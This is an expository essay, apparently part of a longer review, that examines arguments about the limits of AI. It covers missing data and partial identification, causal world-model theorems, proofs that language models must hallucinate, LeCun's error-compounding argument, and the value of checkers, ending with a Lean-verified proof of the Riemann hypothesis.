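Average loss also gives little weight to rare tokens that matter a lot. For example, a worked problem might have 1,000 tokens, only one of which is the answer. A model that raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 50% to 99% becomes far more useful, but its average loss on the text falls by only about 0.0007. The two fits of the scaling law give predictions for the same model that differ by about fifty times that amount. Forecasters who use scaling laws to predict when advanced AI will arrive therefore need a separate argument linking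 loss to ability.

Reaching the irreducible error on human writing can take more than human ability. If a text gives the product of two large prime numbers and then lists the primes, the author probably chose the primes first and multiplied them, and never had to factor the product. But the product determines the primes, so their digits add almost nothing to the irreducible error, and a system would have to factor the product to reach that error. Such cases may be too rare for a model to learn from them, and some may require more computation than is feasible.

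The formula applies only to next-token prediction on a particular kind of text. If a system then trains on problems with checkable answers, its reward depends on whether its answers are correct, however they are worded, so the value of $E$ for human text doesn't limit how often it can answer correctly.

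## Missing data and whether machines can handle it better than people

A learner that lacks data can usually improve by collecting more, though slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. But more data don't help if the same part is always missing. Dominitz and Manski base their doubts about artificial superintelligence on this kind of identification problem. They point out that almost all data collected to guide decisions have such gaps. In the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey, more than 40% of the answers about income are missing, and the response rate fell from close to 90% to 67% in a decade. Recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%.

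### The width of the interval

Suppose we want the average of an outcome $y$ that lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $r$ of the population responds when asked. The average over everyone combines two groups:

$$E[y] = r\,E[y \mid \text{responds}] + (1-r)\,E[y \mid \text{doesn't respond}].$$

A large enough sample reveals $r$ and the average among respondents, which we can call $m$. It reveals nothing about the average among non-respondents, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

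$$r\,m \;\le\; E[y] \;\le\; r\,m + (1-r).$$

The width of this interval is $1-r$, the fraction of the population whose outcomes are missing. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula.

In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski analyse, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, and the response rate was below 1.4%. If the rate was 1.3% and every non-respondent opposed Trump, support in the whole population would be 0.013 × 0.544, or about 0.7%. If every non-respondent supported him, it would be about 99.4%. Increasing the number of respondents from 1,000 to a million reduces the usual margin of error for random sampling from about 3 percentage points to about 0.1, but the interval from 0.7% to 99.4% stays the same if only 1.3% of people respond.

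### Assumptions that narrow it

Pollsters reduce this interval to the single number they report by assuming that the data are missing at random, meaning that non-respondents have the same average outcome as respondents. In practice, they make this assumption separately within groups, such as people of the same age and education, and weight the groups to match the population.

A bounded-variation assumption is weaker. It says that the respondents' average exceeds the non-respondents' average by at least $\delta_0$ and at most $\delta_1$, where $\delta_0$ may be negative. The interval becomes

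$$m-(1-r)\,\delta_1 \;\le\; E[y] \;\le\; m-(1-r)\,\delta_0.$$

Setting both limits to zero gives the missing-at-random assumption. For the poll, some possible choices give these results:

| Assumed support among non-respondents | Support in the whole population |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0.7% to 99.4% |
| Within 10 points of respondents | 44.5% to 64.3% |
| Within 5 points | 49.5% to 59.3% |
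| Within 2 points | 52.4% to 56.4% |
| The same as respondents | 54.4% |

The poll therefore shows majority support only if Trump's support among respondents is less than about 4.5 points higher than among non-respondents.

Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting a sharp conclusion based on an assumption without a credible foundation. Past elections could help set the limits, because the vote eventually shows how far off the polls were. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study of 4,221 state-level polls from 1998 to 2014 that could serve this purpose, but using it requires the further assumption that polling errors in those years resemble today's. They suggest combining follow-up studies of non-respondents with election results.

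The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the missing-at-random assumption becomes more plausible as researchers take more background variables into account. Manski replied that there is no general reason to expect this, and that adding a variable can make a true assumption false. Suppose half of a party's supporters and half of its opponents respond to a poll, so the data are missing at random. A contact list includes everyone who supports the party or responds to polls. Some respondents on the list oppose the party, but all the non-respondents on it support the party, so the data within the list are not missing at random.

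### Treatments and their unseen outcomes

Choosing a treatment involves missing data even if every patient answers every question. A patient who received treatment A has no observed outcome under treatment B. The formula for non-response therefore applies to each treatment separately. The average outcome that treatment A would produce in the whole population lies in an interval whose width is the fraction of people who didn't receive A.

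Suppose 60% of patients received A, of whom 70% recovered, and 40% received B, of whom 50% recovered. If everyone had received A, between 42% and 82% would have recovered. For B, the range is 20% to 80%. Giving everyone A instead of B could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 38 percentage points or raise it by as much as 62. With two treatments, this interval is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the records alone never show which treatment is better on average.

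If a coin flip had decided who received A, the missing-at-random assumption would follow from the known procedure, and the estimated effect would be the difference in recovery rates, 20 points. But in real trials, patients drop out. If 10% drop out of each group and the recovery rates among the rest are 70% and 50%, the effect is between 8 and 28 points, assuming nothing about the dropouts. That whole interval is above zero, so A is still better.

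A decision maker can also act on a wide interval. With the observational records, the maximum regret is 0.38 if everyone gets A and 0.62 if everyone gets B, so A is the minimax-regret choice between the two. Giving A to 62% of new patients and B to the rest reduces the maximum regret to about 0.24. Assigning those patients at random, by coin or computer, also creates an experiment.

Economists have looked for other ways to obtain a single answer. Selection models use equations to describe the choices that determine which outcomes are observed, such as whether a person accepts a job at the offered wage. Other designs estimate the effect only for a subgroup. For example, researchers can use a mailing that encourages people to vote to estimate the effect of voting on the people it persuaded. Dominitz and Manski object that selection models also rest on doubtful assumptions, and that the average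 effect for such a subgroup is not what a decision maker needs.

### Intelligence as choosing a realistic state space

Dominitz and Manski define intelligence as the ability to specify a realistic state space. They don't count fast calculation, since people have always used devices such as the abacus and the slide rule without thinking them more intelligent than themselves. In the poll, the state space is the set of possible levels of support among non-respondents. Allowing only 54.4% shows incredible certitude, while allowing everything from 0% to 100% may ignore what is known about voters, an error they call nihilism. They admit that this definition shifts the vagueness to the words "realistic" and "credible".

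In the published work they found, machine learning researchers handle missing data by deleting incomplete cases, weighting the remaining ones or filling the gaps with artificial values. For example, some programs fill in parts of CT scans that metal in the patient's body obscures. Researchers using these methods usually assume that data are missing at random. None of this work uses weaker assumptions that give an interval. They also quote a survey of the field that describes values not missing at random as usually impossible to handle. They worry that huge datasets will lead people to think missing data no longer matter, and that researchers in the field care more about the quantity of data than the quality.

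They conclude that current kinds of machines will not do better than people at developing credible assumptions. They extend this conclusion to other identification problems, such as applying findings from one population to another and choosing among climate models when there is only one climate history to compare them with. But they concede that an AI system might someday find a better approach to uncertainty that people can't now imagine, and they call it "foolhardy" to rule this out. They also acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods.

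### Testing algorithms across possible populations

A test set from the same source as the training data usually has the same gaps. A program trained and tested on poll respondents can score perfectly and still be wrong about people who didn't respond. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose a different out-of-sample (OOS) test. They would judge a procedure by its expected loss over all the training samples it might have received, for every population that might have generated the data and every population where the procedure might be used. They favour maximum regret as the final score.

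One of their examples is a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Let welfare be 1 for a healthy patient under monitoring, 0 for an ill patient under monitoring, and, say, 0.8 for any patient under aggressive treatment. If the probability of illness is $p$, monitoring gives an expected welfare of $1-p$, so aggressive treatment is better when $p$ is above 0.2. A wrong choice lowers expected welfare by $|p-0.2|$. The algorithm's expected regret is this loss multiplied by the probability, over possible training samples, that its estimate of $p$ falls on the wrong side of 0.2.

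If $p$ is 0.22 and the algorithm chooses wrongly for 45% of training samples, its expected regret is 0.009. If $p$ is 0.5 and it chooses wrongly for only 10%, its expected regret is 0.03. Expected regret is higher in the second case even though mistakes are rarer, which an accuracy score would not reflect. The evaluator repeats the calculation for a grid of possible situations and takes the largest expected regret.

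The method is practical only for small problems so far. Dominitz and Manski say it can't yet handle a case like a study of heart-attack testing that used almost 250,000 emergency-room visits and over 16,000 patient characteristics. A reviewer of their paper objected that machine learning had "produced breakthroughs that would have been unimaginable 15 years ago". They replied that this progress came mainly from more data, faster hardware and new methods such as deep networks, and that they saw no reason to credit the usual tests for it.

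Their claim that the usual tests "cannot yield generalizable lessons" is too strong. Testing on held-back examples gives a guarantee about performance on new cases from the same population, and image classifiers kept nearly the same ranking when researchers built new test sets. The criticism is sound when the population changes or when part of it never appears in the data. In those cases, their own method depends on someone listing the right populations, because it takes the maximum only over those listed.

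### From a shared limit to a comparison

A person and a machine with the same data and the same assumptions get the same interval, so the mathematics gives neither an advantage. Dominitz and Manski's prediction about machines rests instead on a judgement about who will choose better assumptions. Their evidence is the standard practice of people who build prediction software. That practice is weaker evidence about a language model that can read the literature on partial identification and write code for any of its methods.

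Their definition of intelligence also excludes skill at calculation, a likely advantage of machines. When several variables have missing data, the narrowest interval that the assumptions allow can be hard to calculate, and a decision maker who uses a wider one may make a worse choice. In Wald's theory, a procedure with lower risk is better whether the improvement comes from judgement or from calculation.

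A system may also find information in records that people rarely had time to use. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, used language models to do this for customer ratings. Many customers never give a rating, but companies keep the transcripts of their conversations. A model estimates from each transcript how well the conversation went. The researchers don't substitute these estimates for the missing ratings. They assume only that, among customers with the same true opinion and the same recorded characteristics, the estimates have the same distribution for those who gave ratings and those who didn't.

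A simplified example shows why this helps. Of 1,000 customers, 300 report being satisfied, 100 report being dissatisfied and 600 give no rating. Without further information, the share of satisfied customers lies between 30% and 90%. The model labels 80% of the satisfied raters' conversations "good" and 20% of the dissatisfied raters'. It labels half of the other 600 conversations "good". If $s$ is the share of satisfied customers among those 600, then

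$$0.8\,s + 0.2\,(1-s) = 0.5,$$

so $s$ is 0.5 and 60% of all customers are satisfied. Assuming that ratings are missing at random would have given 75%. The model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it makes the same kinds of errors in both groups. If it labelled conversations by coin flip, the equation would hold for every $s$ and the interval would stay as wide as before. With five possible ratings and only two labels, there are too few equations for a single answer, but the interval still narrows.

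In tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly artificial data, the intervals were about 89% narrower than without the readings. The intervals depend on an assumption that the observed data can't confirm. If the model labelled only 70% of the satisfied non-raters' conversations "good", for example, the true share of satisfied customers would be 66%, not 60%. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate how the interval widens as the assumption weakens. They warn that giving the model more personal information about customers may improve its readings but make the assumption less plausible, because the readings may then reflect traits that affect whether a customer gives a rating.

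This work combines AI with the sort of interval that Dominitz and Manski recommend, although people designed the method and chose the assumption. It also requires some true ratings. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies the case where nobody observes the true answer and several models may share the same errors. It proves that, without further restrictions, one can learn nothing from the models' answers about how common the true condition is. Asking more models, or asking the same one many times, doesn't solve the problem.

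### Measuring skill at choosing assumptions

Choosing credible assumptions is a skill, and tests can compare how well people and machines do it. An examiner could hide outcomes that are already known, ask each contestant for a range, and penalize ranges that are wide or miss the true value. The tests could use old polls, or surveys whose non-respondents later appear in tax records. Contestants could learn from the results, but applying the lessons to a new survey would again mean assuming that it resembles the old ones. Dominitz and Manski don't cite a test of this kind.

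*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) measures a related skill. It contains 174 questions about cause and effect from 73 published papers and three textbooks, with the data needed to answer them. For each question, a system has to specify a research design and then estimate the effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which newer models have since replaced, chose the right general type of design in 81% of cases but got every detail of the design right in only 38%. Its estimate fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval in 83% of cases.

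Some errors were serious. In 24 cases, the model treated the data as if they came from a randomised trial, when the correct design adjusted for 25 characteristics of the children and their families. Dominitz and Manski worry about this kind of unjustified assumption, but all 24 cases came from one set of examples about home visits, so they may be one mistake repeated. Other errors were closer to disagreements over terms. In 28 of the 44 questions that compared people just above and just below a cutoff, the model gave the effect a different technical name from the answer key's.

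No people took the test, so the 38% doesn't show that the model did worse than an economist would. The test also accepted only one answer to each question, although several designs may be defensible. Since the answers come from published studies, a high score would show that a system can reproduce the assumptions experts make, not that those assumptions are true. Many are the kind that Dominitz and Manski criticise for giving a single answer too easily.

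Other tests cover the steps before the analysis. *InterveneBench* (2026) requires models to design studies of real policies and state the assumptions each design needs, and *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how AI agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

### Learning by intervention

Experiments can answer questions that no amount of passive observation can. Suppose two switches, X and Y, are each on half the time and match in 90% of observations. The records would look the same whether X controls Y or Y controls X. But if a learner switches X on, Y will be on 90% of the time if X controls it and 50% of the time if it doesn't. With 20 such trials, a learner that concludes X controls Y when Y is on at least 15 times will be wrong at most about 2% of the time, whichever switch is in control.

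An AI system that can run experiments therefore doesn't face the limit that applies to a fixed set of records. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes a method that selects each intervention by calculating expected information and uses a language model only to evaluate the result.

People can run experiments too, so a machine would need to choose them better, run more of them or learn more from each to gain an advantage. Some data would still be missing for both. A pollster can randomly offer some people money to respond, but some of them will still refuse, and nobody can rerun the climate's history.

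### What low regret implies about an agent's knowledge

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision after someone has changed its environment in a known way. They prove that if the agent has low regret under a large enough range of such changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact if the agent is always optimal, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

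The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is on, and we tell it that someone will switch Y off with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. If Y would normally be on with probability $p$, the best bet is "on" as long as $(1-q)\,p$ is above one half. If an optimal agent changes its bet at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ is 0.8. Comparing the values of $p$ found with X forced on and with X forced off shows whether X affects Y.

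The theorem also implies that if the training data can't distinguish two causal models that call for different actions, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and symptoms, and so must any medical AI that matches the doctor. This supports Dominitz and Manski's point that data of the same kind can't fill the gap, but it gives no reason to expect people to fill it better than machines.

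The theorem requires good performance under a very wide range of changes, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to sequences of decisions in 2025.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two predictions about an action it must attempt $n$ times, that it will succeed at most $k$ times or that it will succeed more often. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches shows roughly how likely the action is to succeed. If the true probability of a transition is $P$ and the agent's success rate is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible one, the error in the reconstructed probability is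 at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered accurate models on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

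Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that missing variables, limited data and unpredictability all limit how well an agent can learn such a model. Where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, the agent has to learn by acting, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds. They say these limits apply to any agent, "natural or artificial".

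Their proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, which is rarely true when data are missing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi shows that an agent that sees only part of the state must still remember enough to tell apart situations where the tests have different answers, but its choices may no longer reveal the underlying probabilities.

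Nayebi also proves that some questions can't be answered even with perfect knowledge of each action's average effect. Suppose a flawless trial finds that half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial would give the same results in both cases, however large it was. A doctor choosing one policy for all patients doesn't need to know which is true, because the recovery rate is the same either way. But to find out whether the drug saved a particular patient, the doctor needs another assumption or another kind of measurement, such as a test that shows which patients respond to the drug.

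## Arguments that language models must make errors

A language model can produce an answer even when its data contain none. Models have invented birthdays, article titles and court cases and stated them as confidently as real ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and some have offered proofs that no language model can avoid them. Yann LeCun has argued that any long output from a language model will almost surely contain an error. The mathematics behind these claims is correct, but most of it describes a model that answers every question from memory, in one attempt, with nothing to check the result.

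### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) deals with arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule connects to the rest of the training data. One example is a post about who had a tuna sandwich for lunch, where and on which day. A model can't infer these details from posts about other people's lunches. The result doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523.

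If the training data contain 1,000 statements about lunches, and 200 of them report a fact that appears nowhere else in the data, the chance that the next such statement reports a new fact is about 20%. This estimate, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because any one of the 1,000 statements can be treated as the next one, and that statement is new relative to the others exactly when its fact appears only once.

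The argument also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala extend this to models that generate statements. If a calibrated model generates each statement in some group with probability $z$, those statements must also have an average probability of $z$ in real text. A model that only repeated its training data would not be calibrated, because it would give zero probability to statements that make up 20% of new text. A calibrated model therefore has to give at least about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

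The exact result holds for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99% over the training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $m$ is the share of statements whose fact appears once, $F$ and $H$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements of this kind, and $n$ is the number of training documents. With $m = 0.2$, a million documents and a million possible false statements for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19% of its statements about lunches. If its miscalibration is 0.15, this lower bound drops to about 4%.

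The argument uses facts seen once only to estimate the error rate. The predicted errors concern facts the model never saw, and a model with perfect memory could correctly repeat every fact it saw once.

The theorem assumes that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, with no errors and at most one arbitrary fact each. In its simplest form, it also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This last assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn their habits. Kalai and Vempala also point out that most books and articles appear many times online, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. There must be another cause, perhaps models' limited capacity to store their training data.

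*Innovation* (2026) notes that the framework defines truth oddly. A fact is whatever the source of the documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala write that this definition could be dropped without changing their results. The definition makes little difference for lunches, since nearly every guess about an unrecorded lunch is false, but under it a model that discovered a new theorem would also count as hallucinating.

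### From false statements to wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They did this by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the training source and the other half are random errors. A language model can take the test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If it misjudges a share $w$ of the items, its error rate when generating statements satisfies

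$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2w - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

In the proof, the model accepts a share $a$ of the errors and rejects valid statements that make up a share $b$ of real text, so $w = (a+b)/2$. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they have a probability of at least $a$. If the model is calibrated at the threshold, it gives the rejected statements the same total probability as real text does, which is $b$. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, so rejected errors account for at least $b - |V|/|E|$. The total probability of errors is therefore at least $a + b - |V|/|E|$, which equals $2w - |V|/|E|$.

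Birthdays are the standard example of an arbitrary fact, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If the training data contain 100 million examples and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least about 18% of the time. This assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues also proved that an efficient algorithm can stay calibrated with an error rate of about 20%, so the lower bound cannot be much higher.

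They also explain why ordinary training produces calibrated models. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual text. If 20% of future statements will be new and the model reserves a probability $q$ for new statements, the part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-0.2\ln q - 0.8\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.2$. A model that reserved less could reduce its loss by reserving more. The argument applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Later training pursues other goals and can undo the calibration. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

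Other errors don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, one. The bound on arbitrary facts doesn't apply to such questions, and a better model can get them right.

### Abstaining, looking things up and changing the score

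Developers don't have to release a calibrated base model. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable in general.

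Abstaining prevents false statements but doesn't supply the missing facts. If 20% of the questions ask for birthdays missing from the training data, a system that relies on those data can answer at most about 80% correctly, plus one in 365 of the rest by luck. This limit holds whether or not the system is calibrated. Access to a search engine or a database removes the limit for any recorded birthday, just as a new input can lower the irreducible error of a prediction.

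Whether a model abstains depends partly on how developers score it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. Of ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a random date has an expected score of 1/365, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. In Wald's terms, the test uses a loss function under which abstaining is a dominated action. A search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

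Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose three points by answering, and one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point. This scoring makes honesty the best policy only for a model that can tell how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers or internal activity carried information about their accuracy. For example, a model that gives three different birthdays for the same person probably doesn't know the right one.

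### A truth designed to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion without using statistics. They represent the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question, and they count any departure from it as a hallucination. They list all the models in some class, treating each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. Putnam used the same method to build a sequence that a given prediction program fails to predict.

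A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to the hundredth question, for example, now has to differ from all of the first hundred models' answers, so the hundredth model is wrong about that question and every later one.

Xu and colleagues infer that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, because their formal world "is a part of the real world". This doesn't follow. The proof defines the truth so that it contradicts the models' answers, whereas people's birthdays don't depend on what any model answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same mistake in concluding that even the largest and best-trained model will always hallucinate on some questions. The theorem establishes that for any list of models, some possible truth would make them all err, but not that the actual truth does.

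For some fixed sets of questions, no program can answer every question correctly. One example is the problem of deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. Xu and colleagues list this problem along with others that would take any program too long, such as writing out every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. For $n$ = 100 there are about $10^{30}$ strings, so no person or computer could finish. But a system that reports that it can't answer such a question hasn't made a false statement.

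A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions without doing harm, for example if it fails only on questions longer than a million characters. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, even when the set of questions that cause one stays infinite. The result requires only some prior knowledge of how long the questions are. It assumes nothing about how answers to different questions are related, so it may require an enormous amount of data. In the worst case, the learner would have to see nearly every question it is likely to face.

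Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to systems with external sources of knowledge. Their result, unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, gives no error rate for any actual set of questions, so it can't explain how often real models make errors.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun, who also denies that any intelligence is general, has a different argument, which concerns the length of an output. Today's language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time and base each token on the ones before it. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct is

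$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e$ = 0.001, this chance halves about every 700 tokens. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, it is about one in 22,000. LeCun still called autoregressive models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: every token has the same probability of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged at least one of these, calling independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

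The result changes if errors come in clusters. An error rate of 0.001 means an average of ten errors per 10,000-token answer. If one answer in ten contains 100 errors and the others contain none, the average is the same, but 90% of the answers are correct. Errors may well cluster like this, since misinterpreting a question tends to produce many related errors.

Recovery matters even more when only the final result counts. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and, once off track, notices and returns with probability 0.01 at each token. After 10,000 tokens it is on track with probability

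$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

A contributor to the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argued that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text probably contains mistakes, but its conclusion is right about nine times out of ten. Such a model can write down a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

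The assumption that models never recover from errors was more plausible for models trained only to imitate published text. Authors usually remove their mistakes before publication, so such text contains few examples of someone noticing and fixing an error. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for reaching the right answer, so correcting a mistake can increase its reward.

Producing one token at a time isn't a handicap in itself either. People also speak one word at a time, and, as Kalai and Vempala point out, one can write any probability distribution over whole texts as a series of probabilities for the next token.

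### What a checker changes

A checker is anything that can tell reliably whether a piece of work is correct, such as a program that verifies proofs. Suppose a model gets a certain step right only 30% of the time, but can try again whenever the checker rejects an attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

$$1 - 0.7^{20} \approx 0.9992.$$

For a task of 1,000 such steps, a model without a checker would succeed with probability $0.3^{1000}$, or about $10^{-523}$. With a checker, it would need about 3,300 attempts on average.

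The number of tokens a model must write to produce an accepted answer depends on how often its output is checked. In LeCun's example, with an error rate of 0.001 per token and an answer of 10,000 tokens, a checker that examined only complete answers would reject about 22,000 of them, on average, before accepting one, and the model would write about 220 million tokens. If the checker examined each block of 100 tokens and the model rewrote only the blocks that failed, about 90% of blocks would pass at the first attempt, and the model would write only about 11,000 tokens.

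These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. A success rate of 30% might mean that the model always gets the same 30% of steps right and never the others, in which case trying again doesn't help. A correct step can also fail to lead to a solution, so the search may have to restart from an earlier point.

The checker also has to be reliable. Suppose it accepts every correct step and 1% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the model's steps are correct, about 2.3% of the accepted steps are wrong, and the chance that 100 accepted steps are all correct is only about 10%. LeCun's formula then applies with the error rate of accepted steps in place of the model's own.

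LeCun's preferred alternative to autoregressive models is itself a kind of checker, a network that scores how well an answer fits a question, combined with a search for the best-scoring answer. On the podcast he conceded that language models can also generate many candidates and select the best, though he called this "horribly inefficient". The objection is then about efficiency and no longer about whether such models can produce long correct answers. Miranda likewise suggests that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, and proposes measuring whether success falls with length as the formula predicts.

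### Learning a rule exactly

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) make a related case against learning from examples in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. They argue that deductive reasoning must be correct for every input, while ordinary training aims only for a low average error. They call the stricter goal exact learning, a term from early machine learning research.

Their main lower bound concerns a learner that receives random inputs, each labelled 0 or 1 by an unknown rule, and must identify the rule. Let $p$ be the smallest probability with which any two candidate rules disagree about a random input. With fewer than $1/(2p)$ examples, every learner has at least a 25% chance of failing for at least one of the rules. This is because there is at least a 50% chance that the two rules that disagree least often agree on every example, and then the learner can only guess between them.

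For example, let each input be a string of 100 binary digits, read as two 50-digit numbers. One rule labels the input 1 if the left number is greater than the right one, and the other labels it 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one random input in $2^{50}$. A learner therefore needs about 560 trillion random examples to tell the rules apart reliably, but only on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, to bring the average error below 1%.

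György and colleagues show that a learner with no built-in preferences faces the same barrier even if it only has to learn the one correct rule rather than every possible rule. Swapping the two numbers and reversing all the labels turns the rule "greater or equal" into the rule "greater". A standard fully connected network treats all input positions alike and both labels alike, so nothing favours one rule over the other until the training data include a pair of equal numbers.

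The barrier is high only because the examples are random. A single example with two equal numbers shows which rule is right. György and colleagues prove that one standard learning method needs at most 202 well-chosen examples to learn any rule of this type, which separates the inputs with a flat boundary. They also discuss learners that can request a counterexample to their current guess. Like experiments that reveal which of two switches controls the other, both approaches give the learner data that bear on the question.

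György and colleagues cite many simple reasoning problems that language models had failed, and acknowledge that newer models often solve the ones researchers report. They doubt that such fixes will ever make the models' reasoning reliable. Their theorem shows that a good average score can't guarantee perfect reasoning. But a system can reason imperfectly and still produce exact results. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so they rely on proofs that others can check.

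### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. It has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If each line had independently had a one in a million chance of being wrong, and errors could not be fixed, the chance of a correct proof would have been about four in 100 million.

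The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Alpöge's code compiles and that the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is the right one. Experts had already examined that version. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Outside programmers had written some of these checkers in other programming languages, so a flaw in one would be unlikely to affect them all.

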